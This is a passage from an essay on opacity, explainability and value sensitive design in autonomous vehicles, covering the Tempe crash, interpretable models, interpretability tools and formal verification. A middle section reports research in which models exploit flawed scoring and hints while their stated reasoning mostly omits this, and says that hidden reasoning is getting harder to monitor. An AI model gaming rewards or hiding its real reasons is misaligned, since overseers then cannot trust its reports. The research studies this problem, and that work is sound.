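Step 2 has exceptions in both directions. Engineers often correct faults they don't understand. If a classifier keeps mistaking cyclists at dusk for signposts, they can see the error in its output, add a few thousand pictures of cyclists at dusk to the training data and retrain it. But they still don't know what misled it, so they can't be sure the same thing won't mislead it at dawn. Faults can also go uncorrected when they are in plain view. Uber's engineers could read the rules behind the Tempe crash, but nobody caught what those rules would do together.

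As for step 3, many uncorrected faults probably do no harm, either because another part of the system compensates or because the situation that would trigger them never arises.

The Tempe case shows that a system can cause harm without being opaque. Opacity also doesn't guarantee harm. Doctors prescribed aspirin with good results for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

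The remaining argument is that opacity makes faults more likely to go undetected. Suppose that reading a system's decision logic would catch half of its faults, and that testing, independently, catches 90% of common faults and 10% of rare ones. If engineers can only test, they miss 10 of every 100 common faults and 90 of every 100 rare ones. If they can also read the logic, they miss 5 and 45. Opacity doubles the number of missed faults in both groups, which adds 5 common faults and 45 rare ones. Other figures would change the totals, but opacity would still add the most missed faults where testing is weakest.

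Opacity also does more harm when nobody can step in. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque program that flags threats for a security service and wrongly flags an unarmed person. A guard who has to decide what happens next can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If the same program controls a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets, the mistake may kill someone. Users can't easily prevent this by restricting where they send the weapon, because they may not know what kinds of mistake to expect.

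### Explaining to whom, and for what

A system is explainable to the extent that someone can give a particular audience the true reasons for its decisions in terms they understand. Different audiences need different explanations. A passenger in a robotaxi stopped on a bridge mostly wants to know whether to get out. After the crash in Tempe, an engineer needed to know that the software had discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, and a prosecutor needed to know who had approved that rule and what they could have foreseen.

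Umbrello and Yampolskiy similarly argue that a given user may not understand a system even if it is transparent. They treat transparency as a means to other things, such as improving a system, predicting what it will do or tracing the cause of an accident. Pursued as an end in itself, it can do damage. Publishing a car's full source code could help people tamper with it and give companies less reason to innovate, and a detailed record of a car's decisions also shows where its owner goes. They suggest measuring performance, such as whether people who receive an explanation catch more errors, instead of trying to quantify explainability in isolation.

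### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Designers who want a machine's decisions explained can build a model that people can read, or build an opaque one and attach a second program that explains it. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched the original model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation added afterwards must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the person reading it usually can't tell which cases those are.

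Rudin gave the example of heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. For a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked much like the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and it may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues matched its accuracy with a list of three rules, using data from one Florida county. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can read the list and object that it penalises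 being young and male.

This evidence comes from data that fit in a table, where each column already means something. A camera image has millions of pixels, and a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of written rules is unlikely to recognise pedestrians as well as a trained network does. Rudin's group has built networks that support a label by showing parts of training pictures that resemble parts of the new one. This helps, although a person still can't see why the network rated, for example, two patches of feathers as similar.

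The argument that every added explanation must be wrong somewhere also matters less for some purposes than for others. An engineer looking for faults can follow up each lead, so explanations that are right nine times out of ten are very useful, but a court deciding about one defendant needs the explanation to be right in that case.

A car's planner can use readable decision logic even if the car's perception is opaque. Umbrello and Yampolskiy recommend BDI agents, programs whose decisions are written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But Uber's braking rules were readable too, so someone still has to work out what readable rules do in combination.

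### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Language models are opaque networks, but they seem readable because they write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained models in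 environments where a flaw in the scoring gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in under 2% of cases. By contrast, most of the cheating in Thaman's tests of agents came with an explicit rationale, so how often models disclose such behaviour evidently depends a great deal on the task and the model.

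Later experiments separated the reasoning a model writes first from the answer it gives the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model whose weights are public:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

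The answer mentioned the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for the reasoning. If mentions in the two places were unrelated, about 4% of cases would mention the hint only in the answer (the bottom left cell). The actual figure is 0.5%, which suggests that the gap between reasoning and answer is systematic.

The 88% probably overstates how often models admitted relying on a hint, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which found a similar gap, describes the models' awareness of the hint as "systematically suppressed" in their answers. That wording is stronger than the counts support, because an answer is normally much shorter than the reasoning behind it and leaves most things out. The same paper found that faithfulness varied widely between families of models. In every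 family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked by social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for anyone who relies on stated reasons, because users' opinions influence models much more often than leaked answer keys do.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole test, stating in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint may change the reasoning, which may then produce the answer. In one example, the model considered options such as glaciers and grasslands when it had no hint. When given the hint, it skipped those options in its reasoning and arrived at the hinted answer.

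To find out how often this happens, the researchers measured a direct and an indirect effect of each hint. Suppose a hint raises the probability of answer C from 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers then remove the hint from the question but give the model the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there. If the probability of C is now 0.6, the reasoning alone accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 rise. This 0.4 is the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they keep the hint and supply the reasoning the model wrote without it.

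The objection is a good reason not to call such reasoning a sham, because a large indirect effect means that the written steps did lead to the answer. It is less useful to someone trying to catch errors, because a reader who sees only a tidy argument for C will miss the most important fact, which is that a stranger's remark prompted it.

#### Driving models that give reasons

Some newer driving systems also explain their decisions in words. They take in camera images and the car's speed and route, write something like "slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb", and then output a path. *More than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the path depends on the words. Its researchers trained models on driving scenes paired with matching reasoning and plans. They found that removing information about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse, while removing the reasoning hardly changed them.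 They concluded that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training.

Developers can train a model to act more consistently with its stated reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that was rewarded for this, among other things, during reinforcement learning, and reports that consistency improved by 37%. Consistency is easier to achieve than faithfulness, which requires the stated reason to be the actual cause of the action. A car that writes "slowing for a pedestrian" and slows down is consistent, even if it is responding to the brake lights ahead. An experimenter could tell the difference by erasing the pedestrian from the images and seeing whether the car still slows. The difference matters because a car that only responds to brake lights will not slow for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead.

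### Reading the network itself

Written reasoning may be getting less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability research provides another source of evidence because it examines what happens inside a network instead of what the network writes.

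One recent method turns that internal activity into text. As a language model processes each word or piece of a word, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the higher the score. They report the match as a fraction:

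variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A rebuilder that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. The two copies could in theory develop a private code, but initial training on summaries and a penalty on the describer for drifting kept the text readable. To check whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in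 the description, changed related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The method has also helped researchers find a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. Testers could see the symptom without the descriptions, but the researchers used them to trace it to faulty training data, in which someone had translated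 the prompts into English but left the replies in the original languages.

The main weakness is confabulation, since the descriptions include false details. When a text is about a royal dynasty, for example, a description may mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They therefore look for themes and check what they find by other means. This approach would suit an auditor looking for leads better than an accident investigator, who needs details that a description might invent, such as whether an object's history was there 1.5 seconds before impact.

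Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which works on these tools, used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, by splitting them into understandable components and describing how those interact. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong. Translating activity into text is going better. Anthropic's monitors for deployed models now build on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress.

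Some researchers remain ambitious about interpreting neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. The famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons combines unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the model's design and weak tools. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

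Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, opacity in principle is rarer than Wood and Rebera suppose, and more time and better tools could remove much of the opacity that remains. But someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know why a network of billions of parameters made a decision.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a true explanation is of little use if it only makes people trust a program more. This is easy to miss in experiments. If the program is right 90% of the time and its users are right 60% of the time, even a nonsensical explanation will improve their results if it makes them agree with the program more often.

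Bansal, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by using programs about as accurate as the people they advised. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school entrance test. They often did better with a program's advice than they or the program did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

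Readable models don't necessarily help people more, which is a problem for part of Rudin's case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a simple model's formula along with its estimates, and others saw only the estimates. Those who saw the formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, for instance about an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

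Explanations seem to help when checking them is much easier than doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes and a program's suggested exits. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation made the suggestion easy to check. Explanations made less difference on easy mazes, which took little effort to solve anyway.

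By that standard, explanations are little use to the driver of a car that is about to hit someone, because there is no time to check anything. They could be more useful to the user of a software agent. A message like "I am deleting this folder because it contains temporary files" makes it easy to approve the deletion quickly. A list of the folder's contents, with a note that no other copy exists, takes about as long to read and gives the user something to check. The list is closer to evidence than to a reason, and its usefulness doesn't depend on whether the agent's stated reasoning is faithful.

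### Judgement in place of explanation

Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque systems responsibly, provided they have sound judgement, good character and at least a minimal understanding of what the system does. They write mainly about soldiers. They argue that an experienced operator can learn the small signs that a system is near the limit of what it can do, as a dog handler does with a dog.

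They also treat judgement as a resource that fatigue and stress deplete. By default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should consider it only if she expects to run out of judgement before she has made all the critical decisions ahead of her, and if no predictable system or capable subordinate could take on some of the work. Even then, she might limit it to a small area, a short period or one kind of target, such as incoming missiles. If she lacks the self-knowledge to make this choice, her superior should make it for her.

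The Tempe crash is a reason for caution about relying on an operator's familiarity with a system, since the operator had probably learned from experience with the car that she could look away. A dog handler sees a dog's mistakes often enough to learn the signs, but someone who works with a machine that fails once in a million miles may never see a failure. Developers also retrain some systems within weeks, as Wood and Rebera themselves point out, so an operator may know a version that no longer exists.

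Wood and Rebera also argue that this human sensitivity can't be written down as rules, since programmers would otherwise have built it into machines. That would have been a strong argument when programmers wrote all the rules, but nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model recognises sarcasm. Learned systems are opaque partly because they pick up things that people can't codify, so machines may have a skill even if nobody can codify it. A better reason to keep people in charge may be that they can take responsibility for a decision in a way that a machine can't.

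Their account of judgement as a resource has a practical difficulty too. An exhausted commander will struggle to judge how exhausted she is, and in their example her superiors are just as stretched. They add that anyone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This is meant to stop people from losing their skills by delegating too much, but it leaves them with almost no judgement for anything unexpected late in the day.

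Their default against deployment still holds despite these objections, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. They allow an exception when an opaque system clearly improves outcomes. A commander needs evidence about results to judge whether it does, no matter how well she knows her own limits.

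## Turning people's values into design requirements

Value sensitive design is a method for considering people's values while engineers can still change a system, before a commander has to decide whether to deploy it as it is. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed the method for ordinary computer systems such as web browsers and office displays. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as what "a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition includes things like morning tea, but the method concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy and welfare.

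Designers go back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

- *Conceptual:* they work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what each value means.
- *Empirical:* they study those people through interviews, surveys, experiments and observation, and compare what people say they want with what they do.
- *Technical:* they examine the machine to see which values its features help or hinder, and design new features to support the values they have identified.

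An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Friedman's team first defined informed consent, using criteria that included disclosure, comprehension and a clear chance to refuse. They checked five years of browsers against these criteria and found that in 1999 browsers still accepted every cookie by default, as they had in 1995. So they modified the Mozilla browser to list each new cookie in a sidebar. Evaluations during the project led them to add minimal distraction as a criterion, because people who are constantly asked for consent may start answering without thinking.

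The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. A robotaxi's passengers are direct stakeholders, for example, while a cyclist beside it is an indirect one. Designers tend to forget indirect stakeholders. Medical record systems often suited insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but took too little account of patients. Friedman and her co-authors admit that almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder of some systems. As a rule of thumb, they prioritize people whom the system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat.

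### From a value to a requirement

An engineer can't program "pedestrians' safety" directly. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, devised a hierarchy for getting from such a value to something an engineer can build. As Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, explains, designers first translate the value into norms, which state what respecting it means in a particular context. They then translate the norms into design requirements. For a self-driving car, part of the hierarchy might look like this:

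- Value: pedestrians' safety
  - Norm: avoid hitting anyone in the road, whether or not they should be there
    - Requirement: predict that a person may cross anywhere
    - Requirement: slow down where parked vehicles could hide someone
  - Norm: if a collision is unavoidable, do as little harm as possible
    - Requirement: brake hard even when braking can't prevent the impact

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* points out that these steps are not logical deductions. Another team could start from the same value, add lawfulness, and arrive at "yield to anyone in a crosswalk". The hierarchy doesn't show which team is right, but it puts their disagreement in writing so that others can object.

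Even "predict that a person may cross anywhere" doesn't specify how likely a crossing must be before the car responds. Suppose someone on the sidewalk could reach the car's path in one second, and the car needs half a second to react before braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 km/h or less, ignoring its length, the car can always either stop short or get past in time. Above that speed, it sometimes can't do either. A car that always allowed for a sudden crossing would therefore have to drive slowly past every pedestrian near the kerb. Engineers will make another value judgement when they choose the probability of a crossing below which the car carries on.

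Designers can also work upwards by asking what each requirement is for. This is useful with existing software, since its rules may serve values that nobody wrote down.

### A planner for a hidden crosswalk

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and colleagues applied a modified version of the method to a car's speed control. They reasoned that human drivers balance safety, legality and mobility, and that the public will probably judge automated vehicles by similar values. In their scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk where an obstruction may hide a pedestrian.

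They modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The planner estimates the probability that someone is crossing, updates it with each observation, and picks the acceleration with the best expected score. If driving on earns 1 point when the crosswalk is empty and loses 50 when someone is in it, while slowing down scores 0, the planner should slow down once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

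The team ran the planner in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), added a second round of design, which also ended in a test on a car. These tests show that the planner can control a real vehicle, but closed courses have little of the variety of a city street.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated this kind of planner in a similar scenario, without presenting it as value sensitive design. The planner earned 100 points for reaching the end of the road, lost 50 for failing to yield, and lost 5 for exceeding 6 metres a second when it couldn't see whether anyone was crossing. When a parked vehicle hid a pedestrian, the car slowed to about 2 metres a second and got stuck behind the vehicle. With a cruder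 rule, which slowed the car according to how much of the road it couldn't see, the car got past the vehicle but narrowly missed the pedestrian.

Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, tested the planner from Thornton's thesis against one of their own. The objective of Thornton's planner had a term for each value:

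reward = legality + safety + efficiency + smoothness

The rival controller had four modes: drive normally, yield, brake hard, or speed up to clear the crosswalk. Each system kept a safe distance from the pedestrian in all 750 of its simulated crossings. Thornton's planner sometimes braked more gently, but it also slowed for people who were waiting for the car to pass. It recorded only whether someone was in the crosswalk, so it responded the same way whether a person entered from the near side or the far side.

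The comparison wasn't neutral, since the researchers were testing their own design and had simplified Thornton's by assuming that the pedestrian was always standing still. It also compared two planners rather than two design methods, because both teams worked from Thornton's specifications. Still, an objective with a named term for each value is easier to criticise than many of the research objectives that Knox and colleagues audited. But naming the terms doesn't determine how much weight each should get, so a planner with all the right terms can still be too cautious or not cautious enough.

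### Whether the method would have caught Uber's omission

Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Value sensitive design looks well suited to finding that kind of gap. Pedestrians belong on any list of indirect stakeholders, and an hour watching almost any busy street would show that some cross outside crosswalks. Uber already trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers. If someone had also written down a norm about jaywalkers, a reviewer could have noticed that no software requirement followed from it.

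Working upwards might also have helped. An engineer who asked what the missing goal was for would probably have answered that it prevented needless braking. The next question would have been how that might harm pedestrians.

The method depends on someone thinking of the right situation, and researchers who have used it have tended to choose an easier one. Thornton and colleagues put their pedestrian at a crosswalk. Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) did the same in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, which reports on a workshop based on value sensitive design for 16 people from the car industry. Neither team was trying to cover every place where people cross, so neither made Uber's mistake. But their work began after someone had chosen the situation, and Uber's problem was which situations people had chosen.

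The missing goal may not have mattered in Tempe. The discarded tracking history was a bigger problem, and no norm about pedestrians leads naturally to the requirement "keep an object's history when its label changes". To write that requirement, an engineer has to know how the prediction software works and ask what happens when the classifier keeps changing an object's label. The method might well have caught the missing goal, but it would probably have missed the more harmful fault.

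### A proposal for readable and provable decisions

Umbrello and Yampolskiy apply value sensitive design to two values that concern the decision logic, explainability and verifiability. Verifiability is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets its specification.

Their process starts with stakeholders. Engineers, programmers and the car's occupants are direct stakeholders, while pedestrians and the wider public are indirect. Surprisingly, given how much the companies that commission the cars decide, they class these companies as indirect too. Designers would draw out these groups' values with tools such as Envisioning Cards, a set of discussion prompts, and then translate those values into requirements using van de Poel's hierarchy.

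Designers would build the requirements into the car's decision matrix algorithms, which rank what the car has recognised and predicted. One of the paper's examples is AdaBoost, a learning method that trains many simple classifiers and combines their votes. Whoever chooses the training data influences what the algorithm prioritises. If the data include hardly any wheelchair users, for instance, the car may be bad at recognising them. Umbrello and Yampolskiy therefore want designers to consult stakeholders when choosing the data and training the models.

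They would build a BDI agent around these algorithms. Its beliefs are its information about the surroundings, such as "a cyclist is ahead". Its desires are its goals, such as reaching the station, and its intentions are the actions it is carrying out, such as waiting for a gap to overtake. This layer makes the high-level choices, and separate controllers handle the continuous work of steering and braking. Engineers can then see which beliefs and goals led to a choice, and use formal verification to prove that the agent's code obeys stated rules. The paper cites earlier research on platoons, which are convoys of automated vehicles that follow a human driver.

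Umbrello and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the BDI structure, as they describe it, has no built-in learning, planning or adaptation to past events, and that their verification covers the controller's code but not a full model of the vehicle. They also accept that any model simplifies the real world. They leave it to others to determine whether designers can combine this structure with advanced machine learning.

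That question matters here because the proposal already uses machine learning, in the form of AdaBoost. The paper doesn't explain how the combined vote of many trained classifiers becomes a belief that an engineer can read and check. Suppose Uber's car had used a BDI agent with the same perception software. Its belief might have been "unknown object, not moving". In that case, a proof that the car always brakes when it believes a pedestrian is in its path would have been correct but would not have protected the woman in Tempe.

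Umbrello and Yampolskiy also report no implementation or test of the method, and they interviewed no stakeholders. They discuss transparency at length as an example value but don't translate it into a full set of norms and requirements. They claim only that the method gives designers a strong enough foundation to begin from. The paper is best read as a research agenda whose parts other people have tried separately.

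### When values conflict

Designers who consult more people usually have more values to account for, and often can't satisfy them all. Umbrello and Yampolskiy use the term *moral overload* for cases where stakeholders value several things equally but the resulting requirements conflict. Their main example is transparency and privacy, since the records used to explain a robotaxi's decisions also show where its passengers went.

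Van de Poel describes four ways of handling such a conflict, which can be applied to a robotaxi's records:

- *Optimise.* Put both values on one scale, perhaps by pricing each extra week of stored data, and choose the best total.
- *Satisfice.* Set a minimum for each value, such as keeping the last 30 seconds before any collision and deleting everything else within a day.
- *Respecify.* Look for another reasonable meaning of one of the values that removes the clash.
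- *Innovate.* Find a new design in which the conflict doesn't arise.

Respecifying works well here because privacy has several meanings. If it means secrecy, the car should record as little as possible. If it means control, passengers should decide who sees their data. Van de Poel's third option is that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, as when patients tell their doctors things they wouldn't tell their employers. On that view, a crash investigator could see the record of a trip but an advertiser could not. The definition of transparency can change too, from "anyone can inspect the records" to "an investigator can find out why the car braked".

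A Dutch sea defence is a good example of innovation. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, engineers first planned to dam the Oosterschelde estuary, which would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After fishermen and environmental groups objected, the engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

The conflict between safety and progress along the road is harder to escape, because it comes up at almost every street corner and a software team can't build a footbridge at every crosswalk. Participants in Millar's workshop had to decide what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crosswalk at 25 mph, with a pedestrian at the edge who has a 20% chance of stepping out. The car can stop comfortably, braking at about 2 metres per second squared, but if it always stops, four stops out of five will be for someone who wasn't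 going to cross.

Satisficing is a natural choice here, with a fixed limit on risk and as much speed as that limit allows. But a requirement written for one value may, without anyone noticing, reduce the safety margin that another depends on. One efficiency requirement in the study by Kapania and colleagues was that the car should yield only after a pedestrian had begun to cross. This was safe in their simulations, where the software always knew the pedestrian's position and speed. In a car whose perception is late or uncertain, it could do the same kind of harm as Uber's one-second wait.

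AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes research that uses these conflicts as the starting point for design. In one example, a car must either injure a dog or avoid it and risk damage to property. The researchers propose "conflict-sensitive design," in which developers anticipate such conflicts and make them explicit. That seems better than leaving the outcome to weights an engineer chose for other reasons, though developers can only do it for conflicts they foresee.

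When stakeholders disagree, designers can include features that nearly everyone wants and leave out those that some people strongly oppose. They can also negotiate, but Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful stakeholders and be morally unacceptable.

### Objections and replies

Van de Poel's warning depends on having some standard for judging a compromise, and critics complain that value sensitive design doesn't supply one. Brey (2009) classes the method as an approach within computer science, not ethics. If passengers value speed, pedestrians value safety and the company values profit, the method lists all three values but offers no theory for ranking them.

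Its defenders reply that designers shouldn't accept stakeholders' values uncritically. Van de Poel observes that racial discrimination isn't valuable just because some people think it important. He wants stakeholders to examine their reasons together. They may agree on requirements even if they disagree about the underlying theory, much as a utilitarian and a Kantian can both support a speed limit. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different ethical theories draw attention to different aspects of a technology, and recommends using several.

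That answer is reasonable for the many cases where the theories agree. It helps less with setting the weight on delay in a planner's cost formula, where reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten and the car needs one number. But no rival method has a generally accepted way to derive that number either, and this method at least requires someone to acknowledge choosing it.

Another objection concerns who gets a say. In Millar's workshop, participants complained that there was "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders", and they worried about their own biases. Millar and colleagues had deliberately left the choice open so that people wouldn't pick only the most obvious groups, and they argued that engineers benefit from practice at making uncomfortable decisions. Friedman's rule of thumb also helps, since jaywalkers would count as a group that a self-driving car strongly affects.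 But neither reply addresses the power of a company that can choose agreeable stakeholders and that the method doesn't require to act on what they say.

The most damaging objection is that there is little evidence that these techniques produce better results. In 2020, Millar and colleagues knew of no studies of engineers using them that supported the claims made for them. In their own workshop, the groups' lists of stakeholders grew much longer, and participants said they would use the approach at work. But the researchers had asked each group for at least 20 stakeholders, so longer lists were to be expected. They had no comparison group and didn't test whether the resulting designs were safer.

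Defenders can point to completed projects, such as the modified browser and Thornton's planner. *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) adds a case study that used the method to help define requirements for a driverless family car. These projects show that engineers can use the method, but they don't show that the engineers would have done worse without it. A better test, which would cost far less than a fleet of test cars, would be to give the same task to several teams, teach the method to half of them, and count how many known hazards each team's requirements covered.

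### Standards and automated checks

In 2016, the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, asked developers of automated vehicles to report how they handled conflicts between values. Some manufacturers and engineering organisations replied that they supported the idea but had no engineering method for carrying it out. NHTSA dropped the request a year later.

IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, sets out a method for turning values into design requirements. It is closely related to value sensitive design, and its steps are ones an organisation can assign, schedule and audit. A team studies the context in which people will use the system, identifies and ranks the values at stake, writes requirements that trace back to those values, and manages the risks to them during design. To identify the values, the team draws on three ethical theories by considering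 the system's consequences, its effects on people's character and the duties it might breach.

The traceability would be useful after an accident, because investigators could check whether a value had ever led to a requirement. But IEEE 7000 standardises only the design process, so a company could follow every step, rank punctuality above caution, and still conform.

More recently, researchers have tried to automate part of the checking. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) represent human values as goals alongside a system's ordinary functions. They turn these goals into structured social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, which software can check for errors and conflicts. Suppose one rule requires a health monitor to alert a carer whenever a patient's readings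 are abnormal, and another forbids it to share anything without the patient's consent. The software could flag the conflict before anyone builds the monitor, and the people involved could negotiate an exception for emergencies.

Silva Junior and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a network of medical body sensors. The case study supports its feasibility but doesn't show that the finished systems treat patients better. Automated checks are limited to the rules people have written. They can detect contradictions between requirements, but they can't supply a requirement that people left out, such as one covering pedestrians.

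## Proving that decision code obeys its rules

Once a team has written its requirements in a form a computer can read, software can also check whether a machine's decision code obeys them, even in situations nobody has thought to test. This is called formal verification. It is a mathematical proof, usually done by computer, that a model of a system has a stated property.

The most common method is model checking. It uses a model, which lists the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and a property, which is a statement that should be true in every state. Starting from the initial state, the checker follows every possible step from each state it reaches until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample.

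A much simplified version of Cruise's San Francisco crash shows how this works. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe the car: whether it is moving, whether it has had a collision, and whether it has checked that nobody is close by. That makes eight possible states. The car starts out moving, with no collision and no check, and follows these rules:

- A collision stops the car and cancels any earlier check.
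- Once stopped, the car may check its surroundings.
- Once stopped, the car may pull over to the edge of the road.

The property is that after a collision the car does not move until it has made the check. The checker first reaches the state where the car has collided and stopped. From there the car may make the check, or it may pull over straight away, which breaks the property and gives a two-step counterexample of colliding and then pulling over. If the designers change the last rule so that the car pulls over only after the check, the checker finds only four reachable states, and the property is true in all of them.

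It was possible to find this fault without imagining a woman lying under the car, but someone still had to think of the property to check. The proof also covers only what the model includes.

The main practical limit is the number of possible states, which doubles with every extra yes-or-no fact. Thirty such facts give about a billion states, and speeds and distances can take infinitely many values. Engineers therefore check a simplified model or only one part of the system, or use a theorem prover, which proves the property by logical steps instead of checking each state.

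### Checking an agent's choices

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) applies model checking to BDI agents, which make only a machine's high-level choices. Such an agent usually receives a simple alert that a threshold has or hasn't been reached, rather than an exact sensor reading, so it has few enough states for a model checker to explore.

An agent's "beliefs" are just entries in its program's list of facts. Fisher and colleagues' introductory example is an agent with the goal of eating. Put into words, one of its plans is:

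- *When to use it:* the goal is to eat, and the agent believes that it has money and has no food.
- *What to do:* go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record having eaten.

Suppose a designer wants to prove that the agent never buys food unless it believes it has money. The plan requires this belief, but the program tests the plan's conditions only when it selects the plan. A checker that lets beliefs change at any moment will therefore try the case in which the agent loses its wallet on the way to the shop and still tries to buy food. The designer can fix this by repeating the test just before the purchase.

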